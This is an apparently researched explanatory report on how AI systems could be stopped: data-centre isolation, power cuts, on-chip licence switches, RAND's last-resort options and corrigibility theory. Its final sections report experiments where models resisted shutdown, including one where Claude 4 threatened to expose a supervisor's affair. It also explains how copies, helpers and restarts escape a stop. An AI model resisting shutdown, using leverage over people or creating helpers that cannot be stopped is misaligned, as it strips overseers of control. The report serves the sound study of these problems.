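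The formula leaves out the supply of vulnerable machines, which may be large but would eventually limit growth. *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices that Cybernews reported on in 2025. At r = 0.10 with no takedowns, 1,000 copies would grow to 1.8 million in about 75 days. Owners who repair their devices lower the growth rate, which helps exactly as much as an equal rise in the takedown rate.

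### What a botnet takedown achieved

Police have experience with simpler software that spreads by hijacking computers and linking them into a botnet, a network that follows a criminal's orders. The Gameover Zeus botnet, which stole bank logins, had infected between 500,000 and a million computers by 2014. Infected machines passed instructions to one another instead of getting them from the usual central server.

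The FBI and police forces in other countries disrupted it at the start of June 2014. With a court's permission, they redirected the infected machines to a server they controlled, which cut the criminals off. In July the US Justice Department reported that nearly all active infected machines were no longer under the criminals' control. Cleaning the machines took much longer, and the number of infected computers had fallen by only about a third in roughly six weeks. In the formula, that is a net decline of about 0.01 a day. By then, criminals were also distributing a new version of the malware.

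The authorities could succeed without cleaning every machine because a hijacked computer that receives no orders does little harm. Cutting off orders would also work against the system in Anthropic's copying test, in which a model on a separate server directed everything. It would not work against copies that needed no orders because each carried its own weights and agent program. Defenders would have to clean or disconnect each machine, and cleaning at the pace of 2014 would barely slow a population that doubled every week.

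On the other hand, an AI model would be easier to notice than Gameover Zeus because it is a far larger file and keeps a processor busy whenever it runs. Defenders might also find a weakness that all the copies share, because copies of one model tend to respond to the same input in similar ways.

Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown fairly straightforward if a rogue system is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, they say it is unclear whether a shutdown is technically feasible. They suggest making such spread harder beforehand, for instance by having cloud and financial companies check who their customers are. Zhou and Freeman, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), also recommend securing devices against such models while preparing for a world in which "they are here to stay".

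### Copies under the four tests

| Act | Output | Actions | Restart without a new decision | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring a model but keeping the weights | Stops for customers who lose access | Stop once queued steps finish, unless a program has a substitute model | No, unless a program switches models | The weights, in the developer's archive |
| Deleting every copy the developer holds | Stops on the developer's servers if staff also end the running processes | Stop in the same way | No | Backups, partners' copies and anything staff overlooked |
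| Closing the commercial service while a customer runs an isolated copy | Continues on the isolated network | Continue there | That copy never stopped | The customer's copy |
| Taking down an open-weight model's download page | Continues wherever people run it | Continue | Those copies never stopped | Every downloaded copy |
| Clearing most copies of a self-replicating model | Continues from the rest | Continue | Yes, the rest can spread again | Any copy that defenders missed |

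A developer can take a model out of use without deleting it by locking the only copy in its archive. Deleting the weights protects against a later change of mind or a theft from the archive, but it adds no protection if a contractor or customer still has the file. People who cannot delete a copy can stop it only by persuading its holder to do so or by shutting down the machine it runs on.

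## Cutting power, disabling chips and destroying data centres

A model needs a working computer and electricity to run, so removing either stops even a copy that nobody can delete. This also works when staff don't know which process is causing the trouble, because everything on the affected machines stops. The drawback is that it can harm unrelated users, since a data centre serving the furniture maker's agent may also hold a hospital's records and a city's payroll.

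### Disconnecting a site from the network

The mildest physical act is to disconnect the machines from the network and leave them running. Suppose one of the five regions that serve the furniture maker's model is a single building. To isolate it, engineers disable the ports on the routers at its edge or pull out the fibre-optic cables. Large data centres buy connections from several network companies and have private links to their owner's other sites, so the engineers need a current list of every link. If they have one, the job takes minutes. They can also isolate a few racks and leave the other customers connected.

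Customers' requests then go to the other four regions. An agent inside the building can no longer send e-mail or reach a bank. But the model can still answer programs in the same building, and queued messages may go out when somebody reconnects the cables. If agents had taken control of a whole cluster, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, they would still control it after the building was disconnected.

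Isolation destroys nothing, so investigators can examine the servers' memory, running processes and logs before anyone turns the machines off.

### Cutting a site's electricity

A typical data centre keeps running after the utility cuts its grid supply. Batteries take over at once, and diesel generators usually start within a minute or so and can run for a day or more on fuel stored at the site. The operator can stop the machines without waiting for the fuel to run out by switching off the generators and batteries as well. Many server rooms have an emergency power-off button that can be used for this, though it was installed to protect people from fire and electric shock.

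Once the power is fully off, every process in the building stops within a second, though the weights remain on disk. Servers often hold log entries briefly in memory before writing them to disk, so a sudden cut can erase the record of the last few seconds, which may be what investigators most want. Sending logs continuously to another site avoids much of this loss. A database interrupted during a write may also need repair.

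When the power returns, the orchestrator restarts the model unless staff have changed its settings.

### What a fire destroyed in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire while workers were moving them at a data centre in Daejeon. The centre belongs to the National Information Resources Service, which runs computer systems for the South Korean government. Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway* reports that the fire damaged 96 systems directly and that staff shut down another 551 as a precaution. The government later raised its count of halted systems from 647 to 709.

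The outage disrupted services far beyond the building. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* lists postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, public procurement and the cremation booking system. Officials lost their e-mail and used private messaging apps instead.

One storage service, G-Drive, was permanently lost. It held 858 terabytes of work by about 125,000 officials and had no backup. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reports that the interior ministry declared it completely lost within a week. Working files that existed only on G-Drive were gone, but the ministry believed that final versions of government reports had survived because officials also filed them in a separate document system.

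TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* states that the other 95 damaged systems had backups, while Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* cites a lawmaker's data showing that none of the 96 had disaster recovery in place. These may both be true, because a backup is a copy of the data, whereas disaster recovery also requires other servers ready to take over. A system with only a backup stays down until somebody finds and sets up new machines for it.

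That would help explain the slow recovery. Six days after the fire, 110 of the 647 systems then counted were working. Engineers moved some of the damaged systems to a cloud at another government centre, in Daegu, and the last ones came back online on 29 December. The next day, 95 days after the fire, the ministry announced that all 709 systems had been restored. The lost G-Drive files were not recovered.

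An AI developer that lost all its inference servers but kept the model's weights would have an outage until it found more servers. If it lost the weights too, it would have to train the model again. It could easily prevent that by keeping a copy of the weights on a drive in another city.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

The Korean fire affected one site, but on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged several data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran. AWS divides each region into availability zones of one or more data centres, so that one zone can take over when another fails. Drones directly struck two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a site in Bahrain. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* describes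 structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. The third Emirati zone kept running at first, though the strikes indirectly disrupted some of its services.

Many customers had prepared for the loss of one zone, but losing two at once broke the standard recovery plans, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. Such plans work best when failures are unrelated. If two zones each had a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, and the causes were independent, both would fail in the same month only once in 10,000 months on average. That calculation doesn't apply when an attacker targets both zones, because the failures then share a cause.

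AWS customers in Bahrain had more warning. After the first zone there was damaged, AWS advised them to move to other regions. Most did so before disruption at a second zone in April made the whole region unavailable (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region or to anything stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss of customer data in both countries as permanent.

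Most customers in the Emirates had resumed work elsewhere by then. They restored backups or copied data that was still accessible, according to the AWS notice in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Redundancy within one region wasn't enough. Their services survived because they had both a usable copy and servers in another region to run it on.

The Gulf strikes may also have hit servers running an AI model. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military used AWS to run a version of Claude and did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Even if the strikes destroyed those servers, they would not have affected Anthropic's other copies of the model.

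Data centres may also become harder to strike. Tom's Hardware reports that Emirati officials have hinted at building them underground, and that drone defences are another option. Defences against a hostile state would also hinder a government trying to stop a dangerous system inside.

### An off-switch inside the chip

Destroying a building requires knowing where it is, but an on-chip off-switch would work even on chips whose location nobody knows, including stolen or smuggled ones. The chip would stop by default unless somebody kept authorising it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) sets out a design for AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run large models. Petrie reasons that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded and disconnected from the internet, but such a chip also can't receive permission to continue, so it would stop.

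The design puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Each block controls a small but necessary operation, such as directing data to the left or right, and keeps a counter of how much work it may still allow. The licence cycle has five steps:

1. The chip powers on, and every block's counter starts at zero.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner to the authoriser, which might be a regulator.
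3. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. If it is valid, the block raises its counter by a fixed amount.
5. The counter falls by one with every operation the block allows. At zero, the block stops performing its operation until a new licence arrives.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie makes it 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion licences, the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. The chip holds no secret key that a thief could extract, because checking a signature requires only the public key.

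Having thousands of blocks makes the lock harder to break. Faulty addition or routing in one part of a chip can spoil the whole computation, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Disturbing the chip's voltage or firing a laser at it might make a circuit skip a check once, but the attacker would have to succeed thousands of times on every chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator.

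Petrie also suggests mixing several types of block, in case one has a flaw. One type uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block's random number selects. After 100 monthly licences, an eavesdropper would have seen at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. They would typically know 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which takes roughly 2²⁵ attempts, or 34 million. If the block accepts one attempt per second, that would take about a year.

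### How quickly a licence runs out

Withholding licences is a slow way to stop a model. The counter measures operations rather than hours, so a day's allowance would last two days on a chip working at half speed. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but a broken network link could then stop legitimate users too. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough for communication to be restored, for example several days.

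Cutting the power would make the switch much faster, because every counter returns to zero when the chip powers on. The main weakness of an ordinary power cut is that the orchestrator can restart the servers and resume work. With this switch, it could still restart them, but their accelerators would do no useful work until the authoriser issued new licences.

No chip with Petrie's blocks exists. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-enabled controls their lowest readiness rating, but judge that data-centre controls face no technological hurdles. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research. He cites an estimate that development by leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years and sufficiently wide deployment another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Chips sold in the meantime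 would have no embedded switch, and many would keep working after the new ones arrived.

Ansari compares Petrie's design with two others:

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of blocks throughout the chip | An attacker has to defeat many separate locks | The blocks have no single tamper-proof enclosure |
| One supervising processor in a sealed enclosure | Easier to protect physically | A single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |
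| Performance counters already on current chips | Cheapest and quickest to adopt | Weakest against an owner who wants to cheat |

A faster but weaker alternative is to change the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) estimated that existing chips could support licences within a year if they had certain common security features, and public documents suggested that the H100 had them. But firmware may give a skilled attacker a single point to break. Somebody would also have to install the new version on chips already in use, and an owner who expects a shutdown has good reason not to.

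Chip licences have a commercial precedent. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that Intel On Demand makes customers buy a licence to unlock certain functions of a processor. Intel's customers are paying for extra functions, but a regulator's licence would have to withstand attempts to bypass it by an owner determined to keep the whole chip running.

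### Who would hold the keys

Whoever controls the licences can stop every chip that needs them. A government could use that power against a dangerous model, but also against a political opponent's company or a foreign country in a trade dispute. Anyone who stole the signing keys could license any chip, and anyone who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently.

Petrie leaves open how the authoriser should decide, but he proposes dividing the keys among several parties. The number of signatures required determines who can order a stop. Suppose five governments each hold a key. If a licence needs all five signatures, any one government can stop every chip by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, all five must refuse. If it needs three, any three governments can keep the chips running by signing or stop them by refusing.

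This division reduces the risk of abuse by one government, but it can't protect a country that the other key holders agree to punish. It also slows an emergency stop if the holders disagree about the evidence. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI internationally. They argue that controlling dangerous systems after deployment would require more intrusive measures, if it were possible at all. That is a reasonable argument for preparing early, but it doesn't settle who should hold the keys.

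Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, rejects this approach. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since foreign customers may avoid a chip that the US government can turn off. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over alleged backdoors in one of its chips. Petrie's public-key design would reduce part of the security risk, because breaking into one chip wouldn't give an attacker the key to the others, but customers would still have reason to worry about the people who legitimately hold the keys.

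The US Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, took a narrower approach. It would have required exported advanced chips to include a way of verifying their location, but not an off-switch. Officials could use location checks to help find smuggled chips, but would need another way to turn them off.

### Finding the machines

Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw a great deal of power continuously and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect from a distance. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or a constant 150 kilowatts, and that facilities already meter such use. But power readings alone can't distinguish AI from weather simulation, and he found no published study of how often they raise false alarms.

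A rogue system, one that acts outside human control in ways nobody intended, might also run on ordinary computers. How hard it is to shut down then depends mainly on whether it runs in data centres or on widely spread personal computers, a contrast drawn by Barnett and colleagues. In the easier case, investigators trace the system's internet addresses to a few data centres and ask the operators to turn off the machines. In the harder case, they might have to find thousands of household devices, each using too little electricity to stand out. Barnett and colleagues think tracking such a system could be effectively impossible.

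For that case they suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and cyber weapons that spread widely. A grid shutdown would first cut off homes, traffic lights and water pumps without backup power, while data centres with generators kept running. Laptops and phones would continue on their batteries. When the power returned, an infected device could start again from the files in its storage.

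### RAND's three last resorts

The most detailed assessment of such measures is *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from RAND, an American research organisation. It considers three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice against a hypothetical rogue system that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It leaves out local power cuts and strikes on data centres because they would be hard to extend worldwide.

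The first option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, produced by exploding a nuclear warhead in space. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, it would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and data centres may well have comparable shielding.

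A single warhead also covers less ground than people often assume. Vermeer estimates that a field above 75 per cent of peak strength would reach only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

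The pulses could cripple electricity grids even where the computers survived, leaving people less able to fight whatever remained of the system. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulses may not be viable, and that cutting power to a group of data centres would probably be better where officials can identify specific targets.

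The second option is to shut down the internet, which he examines in three forms:

| Method | What it would do | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the routes that large networks announce to one another | Make most of the internet unreachable | Most of the largest networks are probably based outside the United States |
| Shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses | Cause most name lookups to fail after about a day | Software can use saved or numerical addresses |
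| Disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables | Disrupt most traffic by hitting the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key cables | Private links, satellites and smaller exchanges remain |

The domain name system is the most accessible target, because nine of the twelve organisations that operate its root servers are headquartered in the United States and the other three are in allied countries. Its loss would also be the easiest for software to work around, because the system exists mainly to spare people from remembering numerical addresses.

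Shutting down the internet could slow a rogue system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but it would not remove a copy from any machine. Payments, public safety and parts of industry depend on the internet, so a shutdown could severely harm people. Defenders would also have to organise the clean-up without it.

The third option is to release specialised software against the rogue system. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto computers and use up their processing time, leaving less for the rogue system. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue system. Neither exists in the form he describes. To compete with a rogue system that can adapt, the software might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. A built-in kill switch would help people stop the vermin afterwards, but the rogue system might find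 it first.

Vermeer thinks specialised software is more likely to work than the other two options, but still considers it highly speculative. More broadly, he finds that existing tools may not stop a system that has spread worldwide, so governments should focus on prevention and agree in advance how to respond together. Barnett and colleagues take much the same view of systems that have spread across personal computers.

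### Physical stops under the four tests

| Act | Output | Actions | Restart without a new decision | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating one site | Continues inside the site and from other regions | Continue inside; outside actions stop from that site | The processes never stopped | Everything, including queued messages |
| Cutting all power to one site | Stops there | Stop there, apart from those already sent | Yes, when power returns, unless staff change the settings | Files on disk and every other region |
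| Withholding chip licences | Stops on those chips when their allowance runs out | Stop once queued steps finish, unless the program can use other chips | No | The weights and all chips without the switch |
| Destroying one data centre | Stops there | Stop there, apart from those already sent | The other regions never stopped | Every copy held elsewhere |
| Shutting down part of the grid | Stops on machines without backup power | Stop on the same machines | Yes, when power returns | Files on every device and machines with generators |
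| Shutting down the internet | Continues on machines that hold the weights | Continue locally; most online actions stop | Local copies never stopped | Every copy |

Physical destruction is enough to remove a system only if it reaches every copy and the machines that could run one. The G-Drive fire accidentally did this to working files that had no copy elsewhere. Destroying one region would leave four copies of the furniture maker's model running, and destroying all five would still leave any backup that somebody could load onto rented servers.

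## Corrigibility when one system runs as many instances

Most of the stops described so far work regardless of what the model would have written next. Corrigibility is a different kind of protection. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown by the people entitled to order them, so they don't have to overpower it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four minimum conditions for a corrigible agent:

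1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself.

The fourth condition matters most for a system with many parts. Under it, an agent may create another agent only if the new one is corrigible too. A purchasing agent that stops on command but leaves behind a script that keeps e-mailing sawmills would violate it.

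The usual argument for expecting an AI system to resist shutdown is that an agent that maximises some goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to run. This doesn't require a survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example, repeated in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying on may serve one of those goals and conflict with the others, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how much each one counts.

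### What counts as the agent

Soares and colleagues describe one agent with one shutdown button. In a hosted service, "the agent" could mean a single instance, all the instances of a model, or the model together with its agent program.

Suppose the furniture maker's program runs 40 instances at once, each negotiating with a different supplier. Each instance receives only the text of its own session. If a manager types "stop" into one session and that instance complies, it has behaved corrigibly, but the other 39 keep negotiating.

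All instances of a model share the same weights, and so the same trained tendency to comply or refuse, so it makes sense to test corrigibility in the model as a whole. But the furniture maker has no right to stop the whole model, because most of its instances work for other customers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even one agent usually serves several principals, such as the developer, the deploying company and the user, whose interests may conflict. The paper distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. An instance that halted because a rival company's manager told it to would be submissive.

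The model and the agent program do the buying together, and either can fail to stop. For example, OpenClaw's main run can end while its sub-agents keep working. No model has resisted the stop in that case, but the system as a whole does not meet the fourth condition. For the furniture maker, the most useful definition of "the agent" is the model, the program and everything the program has started, because any of these could help place an order after the stop.

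Shutting down is also hard to define. An agent on a single computer can save its state to disk and turn off the power. Soares and colleagues contrast this with an agent that has begun constructing a building. Halting its heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building would require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days. The purchasing agent has a smaller version of this problem if it is shut down after paying a deposit on pine but before recording the order.

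### Why a stoppable agent might create helpers that can't be stopped

Soares and colleagues tried to write a utility function, the score an agent maximises, that would make the agent corrigible. They started with one score for normal work, U_N, and another for shutting down properly, U_S. If the shutdown score is too low, the agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

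A method called utility indifference, based on work by Stuart Armstrong, adds a correction f to the shutdown score so that the agent expects the same total either way:

f = E[U_N if nobody presses the button] − E[U_S if somebody does]

The agent recalculates f for each action it considers. It then has no reason to accept even a small loss to make a button press more or less likely, and it shuts itself down when the button is pressed.

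But the correction also removes any reason to make its helpers stoppable. Suppose the agent can create helpers that obey the button or slightly cheaper ones that ignore it:

| Helpers | Score for normal work | Shutdown score after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Ignore the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent scores one point more with the disobedient helpers whether or not anyone presses the button, because f adds back the whole penalty. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens no matter how small the gain or how large the penalty.

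Another flaw in the correction is that the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the agent expects 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. Because the agent considers only the cases without a press, it expects 10 and builds the arm.

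Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all their requirements. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Koen Holtman argues that his design meets a similar list, including a ban on creating sub-agents that nobody can shut down. His argument depends on three technical conditions and some physical design measures. Today's language models don't maximise an explicit utility function, but training that rewards only finished work could similarly discourage them from writing code that lets someone stop a sub-agent, because that code takes effort and earns no reward.

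### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take another approach, in which the agent is uncertain what people want and treats a human's use of the off switch as information about their preferences.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering a year's contract for oak. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the contract is worth 10 to the company, in thousands of pounds, and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. The manager knows which is true. The agent has three choices:

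- If it signs without asking, the expected value is E[U] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the contract and leaves the switch to the manager, she allows a good contract and stops a bad one. The expected value is E[max(U, 0)] = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best here. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. Deferring is strictly better when the agent thinks the plan might be good or might be bad, but an agent that is certain gains nothing by asking.

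The proof assumes that the human chooses correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach. Adults make mistakes too. If the manager chose wrongly with probability e, deferring would be worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e, which is better than switching off if e is below about 43 per cent. A more confident agent tolerates less error. With a 95 per cent chance of a good contract, signing at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the agent would bypass a manager who was wrong more than about 9.5 per cent of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

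The main objection is that the agent's idea of what people value may be wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey shows that an agent with such an error may ignore a shutdown command, and that the losses can be large. Soares and colleagues had earlier given the example of an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Because it is uncertain only about which drug to use, it does not treat a press of the switch as evidence that its goal is mistaken.

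Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. In their model, the switch is the agent's only source of information. If the agent had another source, it might disable the switch, get the information there and then decide for itself. Designers also can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain agent is less useful.

### A switch that reaches only some instances

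In the original game, the switch always works. The following extension drops that assumption to illustrate how partial control would affect the incentives. It is not a result from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

Suppose 40 instances would each sign an equal part of the oak contract, and the manager's stop reaches only a share q of them. If the contract is good, she lets all of them sign, and the company gains 10. If it is bad, she presses the switch, but the instances that she can't reach sign anyway and lose 20 × (1 − q). Deferring is then worth:

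0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − q) = 6 − 8(1 − q)

| Instances the switch reaches | q | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 6 |
| 32 | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

Deferring is better than switching off only if q is above 0.25. If the switch reaches eight of the 40 instances, an agent that shared the company's interests would do better to shut down all 40 itself than to leave the decision to the manager.

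A more promising contract gives the agent a reason to sign without asking. If the chance of a good contract is 80 per cent, signing at once is worth 4 and deferring is worth 4 + 4q, before any cost of waiting. If waiting for the manager costs 2 in lost discounts, the agent defers only if q is above 0.5. A switch with poor reach therefore leaves more instances running and also gives the agent less reason to defer to it.

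These figures assume that the harm divides evenly among the instances. If a single instance could do all the damage, for example by publishing the company's bank details, deferring would be worth −2 for any q below 1. The value of 0 for switching off also assumes that the agent can stop every instance, but an ordinary instance in a hosted service can end only its own run.

### Other proposals and the single button

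In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study agents that learn from rewards while people interrupt them. In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Its average reward for an outdoor trip falls to 0.5, and it learns to stay indoors. With a different layout, it might learn to disable its off switch.

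"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to behave as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. The paper proves that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property under certain conditions, because it evaluates an action by the best step that could follow. A related method called Sarsa uses the step that did follow, which may have been an interruption, but a simple change makes it safely interruptible too. The proofs assume that the designers chose the right rewards and that the agent keeps exploring all its options.

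The result covers only a single learner. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it doesn't carry over to a group of cars that each use such a method separately, because the cars also learn from one another. For example, if passengers keep braking one car, the cars behind it may learn to keep their distance. A hosted model doesn't learn during inference, but a developer that trains a new version on records of old sessions could introduce the same bias.

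The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks when an agent would try to influence its own shutdown button. Thorstad explains that Thornley's theorem applies to agents that have consistent preferences and care only about what happens after the button is pressed or left alone, not about whether they tampered with it. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers the outcome it expects without one, and reliably cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. Thorstad objects that the theorem doesn't account for the request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. A request can likewise change an agent's estimate of what will happen if it continues, and the agent might also care about obeying.

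Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well however long it runs but doesn't favour a longer run. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way to collect coins on a small grid, and the agents scored close to the maximum both for collecting coins in the time available and for neutrality about run length. Thorstad thinks the method reduces performance too much. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, a neutral agent splits its runs evenly and averages 5.5, while an ordinary agent takes the long run and gets ten. With many instances, it is also unclear which run's length counts. An instance that is neutral about the length of its own run might still start another instance to finish the job.

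Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, suggests giving an AI system shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as its secondary goal. The system runs in a deliberately weak sandbox with a shutdown button just outside it. While the system is too weak to escape, it does the useful work, but if it becomes dangerously capable, it gets out, presses the button and stops. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) made a similar proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They consider the objection that such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but argue that this problem is not so serious.

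Conitzer's informal proof that this would work relies on strong assumptions: any system with a dangerous ability can also easily escape the sandbox, developers test weaker systems before stronger ones, the system presses the button immediately, and people stop building stronger systems once it does. He also worries that a system might first create other AI systems to ensure that its shutdown succeeds. In a hosted service, the orchestrator could also start another instance after the button ended one.

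| Work | Result or proposal | What the stop applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Utility indifference makes the agent stop but not its helpers | One agent with one button, though they require helpers to obey it |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | An uncertain agent defers to a rational human | One robot with one switch |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Some learning methods don't learn to avoid interruptions | One learner, with no single button needed |
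| Thornley | An agent with a preference about the outcome will influence the button | One agent with one button |
| Conitzer | A system that seeks shutdown stops itself once it becomes dangerous | One system with one button that must really work |

Only Soares and colleagues make the agent's helpers part of the problem, and utility indifference fails on exactly that point.

### How often models ignore a stop

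Thorstad examines a shutdown experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considered the most comprehensive at the time. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The experimenters counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

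Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent with a clearer instruction to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and 2 per cent with an instruction that gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

Thorstad doesn't regard this as strong evidence of a dangerous tendency. The study used one harmless kind of task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite the instructions came from one model. A team at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The explanation eliminated it even when the team told the models that it would erase them and install a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation.

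Confusion about conflicting instructions probably explains much of the result, but an agent that keeps working because it is confused is still a problem for the person trying to stop it. An instruction to comply also helps only while it remains in the model's input. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval had dropped out of the input.

Other experiments put models under more pressure. In a fictional scenario that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 learned from e-mails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in similar crises. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation as only weakly positive, partly because harmful action was the only way for the model to keep pursuing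 its goal. The models may have been trying to solve the problem the scenario posed.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models in more ordinary work. They inserted a request to stop into records of agents repairing software or working at a command line, then asked a model to respond. The model could use a tool to check whether a trusted operator had signed the request. In 63,000 tests on seven models, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on a software-repair benchmark, 3.6 per cent on a command-line benchmark and 1.4 per cent in a collection of real developers' sessions.

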